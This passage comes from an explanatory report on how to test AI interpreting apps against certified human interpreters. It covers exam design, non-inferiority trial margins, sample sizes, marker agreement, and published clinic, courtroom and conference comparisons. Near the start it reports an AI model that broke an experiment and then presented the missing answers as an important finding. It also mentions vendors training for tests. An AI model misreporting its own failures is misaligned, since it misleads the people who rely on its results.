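These results may not apply directly to interpreting, because Epoch used a small number of tasks from a single organisation, and its index is much further from research work than an interpreting exam is from interpreting. But the causes Hong and colleagues suggest would also affect an interpreting exam. Benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models to do well on a particular test. Scoring units exist because they are easy to grade consistently, and a vendor that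 needed 80% to enter the court market would have a strong incentive to train for them.

One of the October failures also resembles the bag question in the mock trial, because in both cases the system kept going when something had clearly gone wrong. GPT-6 Astra was running an experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities.

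Testing an AI on real work can also show that it is ready for some tasks. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. A hospital could take the same approach and approve an app for a task such as confirming appointment times before anyone has shown that it can interpret a discharge conversation.

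### Why an exam is still useful

Exams are still useful for testing AI. A hospital manager who speaks no Amharic can't judge a sales demonstration of an Amharic interpreting app, and a vendor that designs its own test can choose easy sentences. In a professional exam, independent experts choose the material and set the pass mark before they know how the app will do, so the vendor can't easily dispute the result.

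A fail is also more informative than a pass. If an app can't handle clear recordings at a moderate speed, it will probably do worse with a tired patient in a noisy ward. The main exception is an app that fails on material it would never need, such as courtroom slang for a pharmacy app. So an exam for people could work well as a cheap first screen, ruling out bad apps before anyone pays for a better test.

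### What an exam for machines would need

The better test should include live conversation. Actors could play a nurse and a patient, with difficulties written into the script. The nurse might trail off just before the dose, or the patient might answer a question the nurse didn't ask. Markers would give an app credit for asking the speaker to repeat something and deduct heavily for guessing. The Sydney police interview experiment shows that researchers can do this while keeping the conversation much the same for every candidate.

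The exam should also check whether the conversation achieved its purpose. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) does this for ten translation setups, using checklists of goals of increasing difficulty. Language models played the people receiving the translations, which makes the test cheap to repeat. But a model might understand a garbled sentence that would confuse a frightened patient, or misunderstand one that the patient would follow. For a discharge exam, it would be safer to ask real Amharic speakers afterwards which tablet they should stop taking, and when.

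Examiners could easily add noise and accents by playing the same script with a quiet background, with ward noise and over a bad telephone line, using several speakers with different accents in each condition. They should report the results for each condition separately, because an average can hide large differences. In WHO's test, the Russian and Uzbek speeches average about 34%, which is not close to the machine's result on either.

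Markers would need to check the full transcript to see whether the listener heard everything the speaker said and nothing else. WHO's criteria already partly cover this, because an interpretation with any invented content can't be rated satisfactory for accuracy.

Human markers are still needed because current scoring programs make strange mistakes. In Braun and Singureanu's mock trials, the machine turned "You may read it" into "Maybe you read it", and COMET, a program trained to predict how people would rate a translation, scored this version 92. Another program, BERTScore, gave the nonsense about the bag 69. Human markers are expensive, but the cost per patient is small if thousands will use the app.

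Exam security would have to change as well. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* warns that scores can be inflated if exam questions have leaked into a model's training data, so examiners would need new material for each round. They would also have to record exactly which version they tested and retest it after significant updates. They should also check that no person is helping. Dai (2018), in *National AI champion iFlytek in dispute over ‘automated’ speech translation*, reports that an interpreter at a Shanghai conference accused the technology company iFlytek of presenting his work as the output of its AI, which the company denied. Examiners could avoid such disputes by controlling the equipment and the network connection.

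Finally, certified interpreters should take the same exam under the same conditions. An app that scores 72% in the noisy version would look impressive if certified interpreters averaged 70%, and dangerous if they averaged 95%.

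## How can one test whether an AI is no worse than a professional?

Suppose certified interpreters and a translation app work through the same passages from discharge conversations. The interpreters make consequential errors in 4.8% of the passages and the app in 5.5%. The difference could be due to chance, and a hospital might tolerate a real difference of that size. Medical researchers face the same problem when a company wants to replace a drug that already works. They use a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a tolerable amount.

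### How a non-inferiority trial works

Before collecting any data, the researchers choose an outcome and fix the non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall they will tolerate. Here the outcome could be the share of passages with a consequential error, and the margin 2 percentage points. The shortfall is the app's error rate minus the interpreters' rate. A sample gives only an estimate of it, so the researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true shortfall in about 95 out of 100 repeated trials. The app passes only if the whole interval lies below the margin:

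observed shortfall + 1.96 × standard error < margin

Only the upper end of the interval matters, so this is a one-sided test. An app whose true shortfall equals the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing.

*Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is the standard American account of the method. An ordinary trial starts by assuming that two treatments are equally good and looks for evidence against this, whereas a non-inferiority trial starts by assuming that the new one is unacceptably worse, so whoever wants to introduce it must show that it isn't. The invented results below illustrate this with a margin of 2 points.

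| Observed shortfall (points) | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | Non-inferior |
| 0 | −3 to 3 | Non-inferiority not shown |
| 1 | 0.3 to 1.7 | Non-inferior, but worse |
| −3 | −5 to −1 | Non-inferior, and better |

In the second row, the app and the interpreters made the same number of errors, but the app fails because the trial was too small to rule out a shortfall of 3 points. In the third row, the app passes although it is almost certainly worse than the interpreters. The FDA warns that a successful trial will rarely justify calling two drugs "equivalent" or "similar". A vendor whose app passed could say that the app falls short of interpreters by less than 2 points, but not that it is as good as they are.

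### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show equality

Researchers often compare two groups, find no statistically significant difference, and conclude that the groups performed about the same. With small samples this is a bad inference. Suppose interpreters make consequential errors in 4 of 84 passages and an app does so in 10 of 84. The difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level, though the app made errors in two and a half times as many passages. The 95% confidence interval for the app's error rate minus the interpreters' runs from about −1 to 15 percentage points, so the app could be slightly better than the interpreters or far worse.

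Feinberg and colleagues made this kind of inference when comparing groups of languages. Google Translate made wording errors in 21% of passages in Spanish and Vietnamese and 39% in four less common languages. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.101), and they described the rates as similar. By a simple calculation, the true rate in the less common languages could be anywhere from 2 percentage points lower to 38 points higher than in Spanish and Vietnamese.

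If "no significant difference" were the standard, a vendor with a bad app would do best to test it on as few passages as possible. A non-inferiority trial removes this incentive because a small trial gives a wide confidence interval, and the app fails if the interval is too wide. The "no significant difference" standard could also fail an app in a very large trial over a difference that hardly matters. If professionals made errors on 4.8% of 20,000 passages and the app on 5.3% of 20,000, the difference would be significant, but the app would comfortably meet a non-inferiority margin of 2 percentage points.

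### How large should the margin be?

Drug regulators usually start from the benefit of the established treatment over no treatment, then decide how much of that benefit a new one must keep. The FDA gives the example of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Pooled results from earlier placebo-controlled trials showed that it reduced the death rate by 2.6 percentage points. To be cautious, the agency used the lower end of the confidence interval, 2.1 points, and decided that a new drug, reteplase, should keep at least half of that benefit. The makers of reteplase therefore had to rule out an increase of 1.05 points in the death rate compared with streptokinase. They did, and the agency approved the drug.

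We can try the same method on interpreting, with ad hoc interpreters in place of no treatment. Nápoles and colleagues found errors in 54% of text units with ad hoc interpreters and 25% with professionals in person, so the benefit of professionals is about 29 percentage points. An app that kept half of that benefit could make errors in nearly 40% of text units. If we treat text units as independent, the lower end of the confidence interval for the benefit is about 24 points. The following margins are based on that more cautious figure.

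| Share of the benefit the app must keep | Margin (points) | Error rate the app must stay below | Errors in an average in-person visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 12 | 37% | 38 |
| Three-quarters | 6 | 31% | 32 |
| Nine-tenths | 2.4 | 27% | 28 |

The professionals made about 26 errors per visit, so a rule that the app must "keep half the benefit" would allow it almost 50% more errors than they made. The rule is even more lenient for consequential errors. At the rates given earlier, in-person professionals made 0.7 of these per 100 text units and ad hoc interpreters made 4.4, so an app that kept half the benefit could make about 2.5, more than three times the professionals' rate.

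The rule is so lenient here because relatives interpret badly. A worse alternative makes the benefit of professionals larger, so the app may lose more of it. If the hospital compared professionals with no interpreter, and counted every text unit as lost without one, the benefit would be 75 points. An app that kept half of that could be worse than the patient's daughter, with errors in more than 60% of text units.

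Regulators know about this problem. The FDA suggests that a stricter margin may be necessary when the established treatment has a large benefit, because a trial of practical size can then show that the new one keeps more of that benefit. It also generally wants stricter margins where failure is irreversible, as with death. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is firmer. It rejects keeping a fraction of the old benefit as a clinical justification for a margin unless someone has considered what losing the rest would mean for patients. EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, objected to the FDA's draft guidance in 2010, calling the choice of fraction subjective. It wanted companies to have to show only that a new drug had some effect. For interpreting, that would mean accepting any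 app that was demonstrably better than having a relative interpret.

The evidence for the benefit is also weak, because it comes from only ten visits and errors within a visit tend to be correlated. If that correlation were only 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1), the lower end of the interval would fall from 24 points to about 15, and the margin for keeping half the benefit would fall from 12 to about 8. A hospital would also have to assume that the benefit hasn't changed since 2005. It couldn't easily collect better data on real patients, either. Staff at the Californian clinic considered it unethical to assign patients to ad hoc interpreters at random, much as doctors won't give a placebo to someone having a heart attack.

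A margin in percentage points can be far too generous in a different setting. If a hospital applied the 12 points from California to Feinberg and colleagues' interpreters, who made clinically significant errors in 4.8% of passages, an app would be allowed such errors in almost 17%. FDA describes a similar problem with the heart attack drugs. As care improved, fewer patients died with or without treatment, so a fixed number of points became a larger share of the drugs' benefit. Later trials of these drugs used ratios instead. If an app were allowed up to 1.5 times the interpreters' error rate, its limit would be 7.2%, a margin of 2.4 points.

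Singh and colleagues chose a different kind of margin for their English–Spanish app, 0.30 points on a rating scale from 1 to 5. They gave three reasons. A common rule of thumb treats half a standard deviation as the smallest meaningful difference, which would be about 0.25 to 0.35 points on such scales. Earlier studies had used similar margins. And bilingual clinicians thought that a drop of 0.30 would start to affect their confidence in a translation without changing its literal meaning. But the margin applies to the average score, so in a large enough trial the app could pass while turning one sentence in 14 into nonsense. If it scored 1 instead of 5 on that sentence and matched the interpreters on the other 13, its average would drop by only 0.29.

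Vendors might ask for a wider margin because an app is cheap and available immediately. The FDA is open to this argument when a new drug has an important advantage, such as fewer side effects. Under the EMA draft, companies should not widen the margin for this reason when planning a trial. They should demonstrate the advantage separately, so that regulators can weigh it against any loss of efficacy. The European approach seems better for interpreting. A hospital could then see, for example, that an app saves an average wait of 40 minutes but makes 15 more consequential errors per 1,000 passages, rather than only that it met a widened margin.

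It is probably best to state the margin as a number of extra errors and ask whether anyone would defend that number. A margin of 2 percentage points allows up to 20 more consequential errors per 1,000 passages, about 40% more than the interpreters make. That is stricter than the "keep half the benefit" rule, but not negligible. A hospital might reasonably want a margin of 1 point for discharge instructions and accept 5 for directions to the car park.

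### How many passages does a trial need?

A strict margin is expensive. If the interpreters and the app have the same true error rate p, the number of passages that each has to interpret is roughly

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ margin²

The 1.96 comes from the one-sided 2.5% test. The 1.28 gives the trial 90% power, meaning that an app as good as the interpreters will pass nine times out of ten. With p = 0.048 and a margin of 0.02, the formula gives 10.5 × 0.0914 ÷ 0.0004, or about 2,400 passages each. This number changes a lot with the margin and with how good the app really is.

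| App's true error rate (interpreters: 4.8%) | Margin (points) | Passages each |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 5 | 380 |
| 4.8% | 2 | 2,400 |
| 4.8% | 1 | 9,600 |
| 3.8% | 2 | 960 |
| 5.8% | 2 | 10,500 |

Halving the margin by which an app may be worse than the interpreters quadruples the number of passages needed to test an app that is equally good. A better app needs far fewer passages, which seems fair. An app that is 1 point worse needs over four times as many as an equally good one to show that it isn't 2 points worse.

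Feinberg and colleagues had 84 passages in each group. If the app and the interpreters had each made 4 clinically significant errors, their observed error rates would have been equal, but the app's true error rate could still have been up to about 6.5 percentage points higher. That would have put it at about 11%, more than twice the interpreters' rate. A study of that size can detect a large difference, which was its aim, but it could not have shown that an app was nearly as good as a person.

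Their passages averaged 78.5 words, so 2,400 of them would take about 26 hours to read aloud at 120 words a minute, not counting the time needed to interpret and mark them. Researchers can save much of this work by giving the app and the interpreters the same passages, because the same ones tend to be hard for everyone. If half of the interpreters' errors fell on passages that the app also got wrong, about 1,260 passages would be enough.

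The formula also assumes that every passage is independent, which is rarely true. Singh and colleagues planned for about seven raters to judge each of 33 lines of dialogue, giving 231 ratings. Several ratings of the same line provide less information than the same number of ratings spread across different lines. To account for this, the researchers assumed a correlation of 0.25 between ratings of the same line and divided the total by 1 + (7 − 1) × 0.25, or 2.5, which left the equivalent of about 92 independent ratings.

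The 84 passages in Feinberg and colleagues' study have the same weakness because they are 14 English passages, each used in six languages. With the same correlation, they would count as only about 37 independent passages, and the AI could still be nearly 10 points worse than the professionals even if their results were equal. A trial of real conversations would need a similar correction. If each conversation supplied ten passages whose results had a correlation of 0.05, the number of passages needed would rise from 2,400 to about 3,500.

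### Rare disasters and the rule of three

Some mistakes should almost never happen, such as telling a patient to take ten times the right dose. A trial may well find none of them. If it finds none in n independent passages, then by the rule of three we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in n.

The rule follows from probability. If disasters happen at a rate of p per passage, the chance of seeing none in n passages is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 passages without a disaster. With 300, the tester could only show that it is below 1 in 100. The rule is too crude for very small samples, but even by the exact calculation, someone who makes no errors in 14 passages, like Feinberg and colleagues' Spanish interpreter, could still have a true error rate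 of up to 19%.

Good apps will often fail such a test by bad luck. An app that causes a disaster once in 2,000 passages, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 passages without one. For an app that causes a disaster once in 10,000 passages, the chance is 74%. The tester can allow for this by running more passages. If only one disaster occurs in about 4,700 passages, that is enough to show a rate below 1 in 1,000.

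Suppose human interpreters make a disastrous error in 1 of every 1,000 passages. To show that an app's rate is at most 1 in 1,000 higher, the app and the interpreters would each have to interpret about 21,000 passages, which few hospitals could pay for. For the worst errors, it is more practical to set a fixed limit for the app and drop the comparison with people. Only the app then has to be tested, and it can interpret 3,000 passages overnight, which people can't. The passages must differ from one another, since repeating one sentence 3,000 times would reveal almost nothing about how the app handles other sentences. It would also make sense to use mostly material in which errors are dangerous, such as doses, allergies and the word "not". The result would then probably overstate how often disastrous errors happen in ordinary conversations, but it would be a better check on the moments when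 they can happen.

### Which professionals, and in what conditions?

The number of interpreters matters as well as the number of passages. Singh and colleagues used two certified interpreters. If interpreters vary as much as they did in the police interview experiments (a standard deviation of about 11 points out of 100), the standard error is about 8 points for the average of two interpreters and about 2 points for the average of 30. Having the same two people interpret more sentences would not reduce this error, because the trial would still mostly measure how good those two are.

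The 4.8% in the sample-size calculation has the same problem. Three of the four clinically significant errors in Feinberg and colleagues' human group came from the Amharic interpreter, who made wording errors in 9 of 14 passages. Without that interpreter, the rate would have been 1.4%. The researchers warn against generalising to all interpreters of a language. A hospital that used their Amharic figures as its baseline would accept an app that made clinically significant errors in 21% of passages, based on one interpreter's results.

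*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a checklist for reporting tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, calls for developers to report how many people were in the human baseline, how they performed, and any important differences between their test and the AI's. Developers also have to justify summarising human performance differently from the model's, for instance by comparing the model's average with the best person's score. For interpreting, it would be sensible to add the interpreters' credentials and training, how the researchers recruited them, and whether they could prepare, take breaks and ask speakers to repeat themselves.

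Differences between the AI's test and the professionals' test are easy to overlook. Feinberg and colleagues gave the interpreters the original recordings of doctors, but a researcher read the same words aloud to the app. A careful reading is probably easier to recognise than a doctor talking while examining someone's leg, though a person reading out another person's "ah" and "um" may sound odd.

Scripted material makes it easier to give the AI and the professionals the same task, but it can be too easy. Singh and colleagues' interpreters averaged above 4.8 out of 5 in every category. When nearly everyone gets full marks, a bad system can look almost as good as an excellent one. The EMA calls a trial's ability to detect real differences its assay sensitivity, and considers a third group on placebo the best way to check it, where this is ethical. A trial of interpreting could use untrained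 bilinguals as the third group, with actors in place of patients so that mistakes wouldn't hurt anyone. If the untrained bilinguals score about as well as the professionals, a similar score for an app doesn't show that it is as good as a professional. The Sydney police interview separated trained from untrained people by a wide margin, so a script can be hard enough.

Real consultations would show how well an app works with interruptions, noise and frightened patients. But each consultation happens only once, so the hospital would have to assign some to the app and others to interpreters at random. It would also need a rule for when a nurse gives up on the app and phones an interpreter. Drug trials usually count patients in the group they started in, whatever treatment they end up getting. In a non-inferiority trial this can hide a failure, because the app's results would include conversations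 that succeeded only because an interpreter took over. The EMA draft rules out ignoring such switches. The trial could count each switch as a failure of the app, and count silence as an error too.

Carelessness in running a non-inferiority trial generally helps the app. Bad recordings and missing data tend to hide real differences, so a company trying to show that its product is better has good reason to avoid them. But in a non-inferiority trial, as the FDA points out, hiding a difference can produce a false pass. A hospital should therefore decide beforehand how well the interpreters must perform for the trial to count. If they are exhausted or badly prepared, a close result may only mean that both sides interpreted badly.

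Testers should compare each new version of the app with professionals, not just with the previous version. Otherwise, each version could be up to 2 points worse than the last and still pass, so five updates could make the app 10 points worse.

### Who marks the errors?

Even trained markers disagree about what an error is. In *Comparing Human and AI-Assisted Evaluation of Interpreting Performance*, Korybski, Broś and Szupica-Pyrzanowska (2026) had two people mark transcripts of English speeches interpreted into Polish. Both had 60 hours of interpreter training and six more hours of sessions on the marking method. On a sample of 100 sentences, 82% of the first marker's errors were also in the second's list, and 90% of the second's were in the first's. The researchers call this strong agreement, and for this kind of work it probably is. But it means one marker found about 10% more errors than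 the other. If interpreters make errors in 25% of text units, the choice of marker could change the measured error rate by about 2.5 percentage points, more than the whole margin in the earlier example.

The same people should mark both the AI's work and the professionals'. Feinberg and colleagues had two researchers mark 20 passages each to check that they agreed, and they mostly did. But one researcher then marked the app's passages and the other marked the interpreters', so any remaining difference in strictness between them would look like a difference between the app and the interpreters. The clinician who judged medical significance saw both sides without knowing which was which, so that part of the comparison is more reliable.

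Random mistakes in marking can hide a real difference between an app and interpreters. Suppose interpreters make errors in 5% of passages and an app does so in 8%. If the app is allowed to be at most 2 points worse, it should fail. But if the markers miss 40% of the errors in each group, they will record 3% and 4.8%. The gap shrinks to 1.8 points, and in a big enough trial the app passes. In Singh and colleagues' trial, the nine clinicians who rated the translations agreed only modestly, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They had no practice round, and the ratings were anonymous, so nobody could correct for strict raters. Korybski and colleagues' markers met an experienced interpreter to settle their disagreements, which takes longer but gives a more reliable count.

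Ideally, markers shouldn't know whether they are judging a person or a machine, but a synthetic voice reveals the machine. Singh and colleagues accept that their raters may have guessed, and argue that this could only have lowered the app's scores. That is likely for fluency, but a rater who was keen on the technology could have been generous about everything else. Having markers judge accuracy from a transcript would solve most of the problem. They could then rate the sound of the voice separately, where blinding matters less because the voice is what they are judging.

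Marking thousands of passages by hand is slow, so testers will want to use AI for it. Korybski and colleagues tried ChatGPT-4o, now an old model. At best it found 85% of the omissions the human markers found, but its overlap with the human markers sometimes fell below 10% as it worked through successive tasks. It also found some errors they had missed. Newer models may be much better, but testers would still need to compare their marking with human marking on a sample of both the app's and the interpreters' work. An AI marker could miss some of the app's errors because it makes the same ones, such as misunderstanding the same Amharic idiom.

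### One result for each language

Testers should report results for each language separately, as with noise and accents. Suppose 80% of the test passages are in Spanish, where the app makes consequential errors in 3%, and 20% are in Amharic, where it does so in 15%. Its overall rate is 5.4%, close enough to the interpreters' 4.8% to pass in a large trial. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether a system should have to meet its threshold in every relevant group. They also point out that a test can represent each characteristic properly but miss combinations of them. In interpreting, a test might include enough Amharic and enough elderly patients but hardly any elderly Amharic speakers.

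Testing six languages separately, at 2,400 passages each, takes 14,400 passages for the app and another 14,400 for the interpreters. If an app equals the interpreters in all six languages and has a 90% chance of passing in each, it has only a 53% chance of passing in all of them. Raising that to 90% would require about 3,800 passages per language. Approving the app only in the languages where it passes is simpler than requiring it to pass in all six, and probably better for patients.

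A hospital network could plausibly run such a trial for Spanish. It might struggle to find enough interpreters for Amharic, let alone markers and recorded conversations, and would be tempted to widen the margin until a small trial could meet it. The EMA draft calls it bad practice to choose an arbitrary margin because it is achievable. When no feasible trial can rule out an important loss, the draft advises companies to admit that they can't demonstrate non-inferiority to the usual standard.

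## How have AI interpreters compared with professionals in tests?

Researchers have run several tests comparing AI interpreters with professionals, though nobody seems to have published one as large as the trials described above. Professionals did better in nearly all of them, but by widely varying margins. In one test, the machine made clinically significant errors seven times as often as the interpreters. In another, the best machine beat most of the interpreters on a prepared speech.

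### Clinic conversations

Singh and colleagues tested LingualAI, an English–Spanish app developed at their own medical university in Houston. They wrote three scripts, with 33 lines in all, for visits to an ear, nose and throat clinic, and two pairs of native speakers acted them out. The app and two certified interpreters translated every line. Nine bilingual clinicians then rated the recordings from 1 to 5 on twelve qualities, without knowing which voice was the app's. The app passed on a quality if the results ruled out its scoring 0.30 points or more below the interpreters. The table shows eight of the twelve qualities.

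| Quality | Interpreters | App | Shortfall | Upper confidence limit | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 4.81 | 4.75 | 0.07 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Meaning | 4.82 | 4.70 | 0.13 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Completeness | 4.87 | 4.73 | 0.14 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Vocabulary | 4.85 | 4.67 | 0.18 | 0.32 | No |
| Grammar | 4.88 | 4.67 | 0.21 | 0.34 | No |
| Clarity | 4.88 | 4.36 | 0.50 | 0.72 | No |
| Clinical confidence | 4.82 | 4.22 | 0.61 | 0.84 | No |
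| Fluency | 4.86 | 3.72 | 1.13 | 1.49 | No |

The app also failed on cultural appropriateness, pacing, intonation and overall quality. For clarity, clinical confidence and fluency, it fell short of the interpreters by clearly more than the margin. For vocabulary and grammar, the estimated shortfall was within the margin, but the trial was too small to rule out a larger shortfall.

The app's pass on meaning is encouraging, but the margin was generous because the interpreters scored so close to the maximum. On meaning, they fell 0.18 points short of a perfect 5 and the app fell 0.30 short, about two-thirds further. An app worse than the interpreters by the full 0.30-point margin would have fallen 0.48 short, more than two and a half times as far as they did. When the researchers tightened the margin to 0.20, the app passed only on terminology. That analysis used only the first two scripts because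 few clinicians had rated the third.

The clinicians' low agreement with each other (0.31) is another reason for caution. Each confidence limit was calculated from 38 pairs of ratings, which seem to be averages for each clinician, script and direction of translation. The ratings came from only nine people, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the limits indicate. The clinicians rated quality, and nobody counted consequential errors, so the trial can't show whether the app made more of these errors than the interpreters did.

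The app took 9.7 seconds on average to deliver each message. Singh and colleagues consider this short enough for a smooth conversation, but over 33 lines the delays add up to more than five minutes. Human interpreters also take time to speak, so a hospital would need to compare the length of whole visits.

Feinberg and colleagues got much worse results for AI when they tested Google Translate's voice mode in early 2026 on 14 passages from recordings of real doctors, including their hesitations and restarts. A clinician found clinically significant errors in 33.3% of the app's passages and 4.8% of the interpreters'. These errors appeared in 42.9% of the app's passages in the less common languages and 14.3% of those in Spanish and Vietnamese.

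| Language | App: passages with a clinically significant error | Interpreter: passages with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Vietnamese | 2 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Amharic | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Arabic | 5 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Swahili | 7 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Burmese | 8 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

Some of the errors could easily have harmed a patient. One doctor told a patient to do something "every morning even if you don't have a headache". After translation and back-translation, this became "If you don't have a headache every morning", which could lead someone to skip a medicine on days they had a headache. In another passage, an explanation of autoimmune disease, in which the body attacks itself, became advice about "self-prevention".

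The study's weaknesses probably don't explain the whole gap. These interpreters had only four weeks of training, so certified interpreters might well have beaten the app by more. It matters more that a different researcher marked each side, because the clinician reviewed only the passages that the researchers had marked as wrong. The two researchers disagreed four times on a trial set of 20 passages. Even if the one who marked the interpreters had wrongly accepted a fifth of their 84 passages, and every one of these contained a clinically significant error, the interpreters would have had about 21 such passages, still fewer than the app's 28.

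The published test statistic implies that the app made a clinically significant error in all four passages where an interpreter did. Those passages may have been hard to interpret. But if the same person translated both versions back into English, that person's mistakes could have been counted against both the app and the interpreter.

The results of the two clinic studies differ less than they seem to. In Spanish, the only language that Singh and colleagues tested, Google Translate made significant errors in 2 of 14 passages, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 43%. Also, unlike Google Translate, LingualAI was built for clinics, and it translated short scripted lines rather than the doctors' much longer passages.

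Google Translate may also be a poor example of what AI can do. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, eight medical interpreters rated translations of real consultations from 0 to 5. The median rating was 5 for GPT-4o and 2 for Google Translate. Both systems worked from typed transcripts and no human interpreted the same consultations, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o matches a professional. But it suggests that another system might have done much better on Feinberg and colleagues' passages.

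### Mock trials and the NTR score

The mock trials that Braun and Singureanu ran in English and Romanian used a script of about 35 minutes. They gave the machine a list of 400 legal terms and some proper names, but no other preparation for the case. They then scored its output with the NTR model, which Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker designed in 2017 for live subtitles. The model converts the points deducted for errors into a percentage:

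accuracy = 100 × (number of words − points deducted) ÷ number of words

For example, one sentence in the English says that the defendant is presumed innocent unless the evidence satisfies "you", the court, that he dishonestly took someone's property. The markers found seven errors in the Romanian version.

| Error | Points deducted |
|---|---|
| A lay listener can't recover the idea of being presumed innocent until proven guilty | 1 |
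| Evidence that "satisfies you" becomes evidence that pleases you | 1 |
| The "you" that means the court becomes an informal "you" | 1 |
| The phrase for "unless and until" is ungrammatical | 0.5 |
| The word for "property" suggests land | 0.5 |
| One verb form doesn't exist | 0.25 |
| "Of it" is missing | 0.25 |
| Total | 4.5 |

The English sentence has 33 words, so it scores about 86% even though it no longer states the legal test. A 1,000-word speech containing that sentence and no other errors would score 99.6%. An NTR score therefore reasonably summarizes how many errors there are and how serious they tend to be, but a high score doesn't mean that every important sentence kept its meaning. The weights are also debatable, since addressing the court too informally received the same deduction as losing the presumption of innocence.

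The machine's accuracy was 93.6% in simultaneous interpreting into Romanian and 91.1% in consecutive. It fell to 87.6% in consecutive interpreting from Romanian into English, the direction in which an English court would hear a Romanian witness. Most of the drop came from omissions, which lowered the score by 0.2 points per 100 words in simultaneous mode but by 7.5 in consecutive mode from Romanian into English.

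Braun and Singureanu compare these results with scores of 97.9% to 98.2% for professional conference interpreters. The machine lost about three to seven times as many points. But the human scores come from another study, in which the interpreters worked on fast, dense conference speech. Simulated trials might be easier or harder for them, and other markers might have been stricter. The project's design includes human interpreters in the same simulated trials, which would give a much better comparison.

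### Experts, students and subtitlers

The machine looks better when compared with respeakers, language professionals who listen to speech in one language and dictate a translation to software that turns it into live subtitles. Braun and Singureanu report that a strong respeaker scored 96.3%. A weaker one scored 94.4%, less than a point above the machine's best result. These scores also come from different material, but they show how much a machine's apparent shortfall can depend on which professionals it is compared with.

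An experiment in Warsaw compared human and machine interpreters on the same material. For *Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair*, Korybski, Figiel and colleagues (2026) held a live event in June 2025 with a lecture and audience questions. Two EU-accredited interpreters, two final-year students and two commercial machine services all interpreted it. The researchers counted the errors in three samples of the transcripts.

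| Sample | Accredited interpreters | Students | Machine services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish to English, 899 words | 5 | 8 | 20 and 19 |
| English to Polish, 667 words | 4 | 14 | 18 and 17 |
| Polish to English, 507 words | 2 | 5 | 15 and 15 |

Overall, each machine made nearly five times as many errors as the accredited interpreters but only about twice as many as the students. From English into Polish, the students' error counts were close to the machines'. These counts treat all errors alike, but the researchers found that more of the machines' errors seriously distorted the meaning. In one passage, the lecturer described a couple taking a child away from a Japanese woman, who then kills herself. One machine's output was "They receive the Japanese", followed by a statement that "he" commits suicide.

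The students had completed three semesters of training in simultaneous interpreting, much more than the four-week courses that Feinberg and colleagues' interpreters had taken. So a machine that makes more errors than students at an event like this could still match some people who interpret for a living. The comparison also depends on the individual interpreter. In the same study, Google Translate trailed the Amharic interpreter by one passage out of 14 and the Arabic interpreter by five, although its own results in the two languages were almost the same.

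### Prepared speeches and unscripted interviews

*Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested 14 professional interpreters, 12 advanced students and five commercial systems, including Microsoft Teams and the Chinese service Doubao. All of them did simultaneous interpreting from English into Chinese, for both a prepared speech by the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak and an interview with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The speech and the interview were each split into two parts. Two experts marked the errors, counting five minor errors as one major error.

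| Material | Best machine's error score | Human interpreters it beat |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, part 1 | 7.0 | 22 of 26 |
| Speech, part 2 | 7.0 | 21 of 26 |
| Interview, part 1 | 14.4 | 3 of 26 |
| Interview, part 2 | 14.4 | 10 of 26 |

The best machine did better than most of the interpreters on the speech, but on the interview it was well behind the professionals, who averaged 7.9 in the first part and 9.1 in the second. The machines had trouble with context and with changes of speaker. Amodei said "that march has just been constant", meaning steady progress, and four of the five systems translated "march" as the month. When he thanked the interviewer for having him and she replied "Not at all", one system combined the two remarks into Chinese that roughly thanked her for not making him attend in person.

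The system that did best on the first three parts beat only 6 of the 26 interpreters on the fourth, where a different system did best. A hospital has to choose an app before it knows what patients will say, so it should expect somewhat worse results than the table shows. The choice matters a great deal, because two of the five systems did worse than every human on all four parts.

Ding warns that the results come from only one speech and one interview, so something other than preparation could explain the difference. The interview was faster, at about 170 words a minute against 140, and had more than one speaker. The speech had also been public for more than two years when Ding ran the systems, while the interview was about a month old, so the text of the speech might have been in some of the systems' training data. An early comparison by Fantinuoli and Prandi (2021) had a different result.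 According to Ding, the machine conveyed nearly as much information as the interpreters, even though four of the five extracts were impromptu, but the interpreters were easier to understand. However, each extract lasted two minutes and had only one interpreter.

Still, a discharge conversation has interruptions and unfinished sentences, so it is more like an interview than a prime minister's speech. The actors in LingualAI's test worked from a script, which may be one reason the system did well on meaning. If so, the results could overstate how well it would do with a patient who rambles or changes the subject.

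Some comparisons make the machine's job easier still by giving it text. Ioannidis (2026), in *Simultaneous Interpreting and AI Text-Mediated Output*, compared the official Greek interpreting of three speeches in the European Parliament with AI translations of the same speeches. Ding reports that the interpreting contained 49 errors and the AI translations 28, with 1.9 major errors per 1,000 words in the interpreting and 1.4 in the AI translations. Because the AI worked from written text, it didn't have to recognise speech or keep up with a speaker, so the result is weak evidence about how an app would do on a hospital ward.

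### When a different score changes the winner

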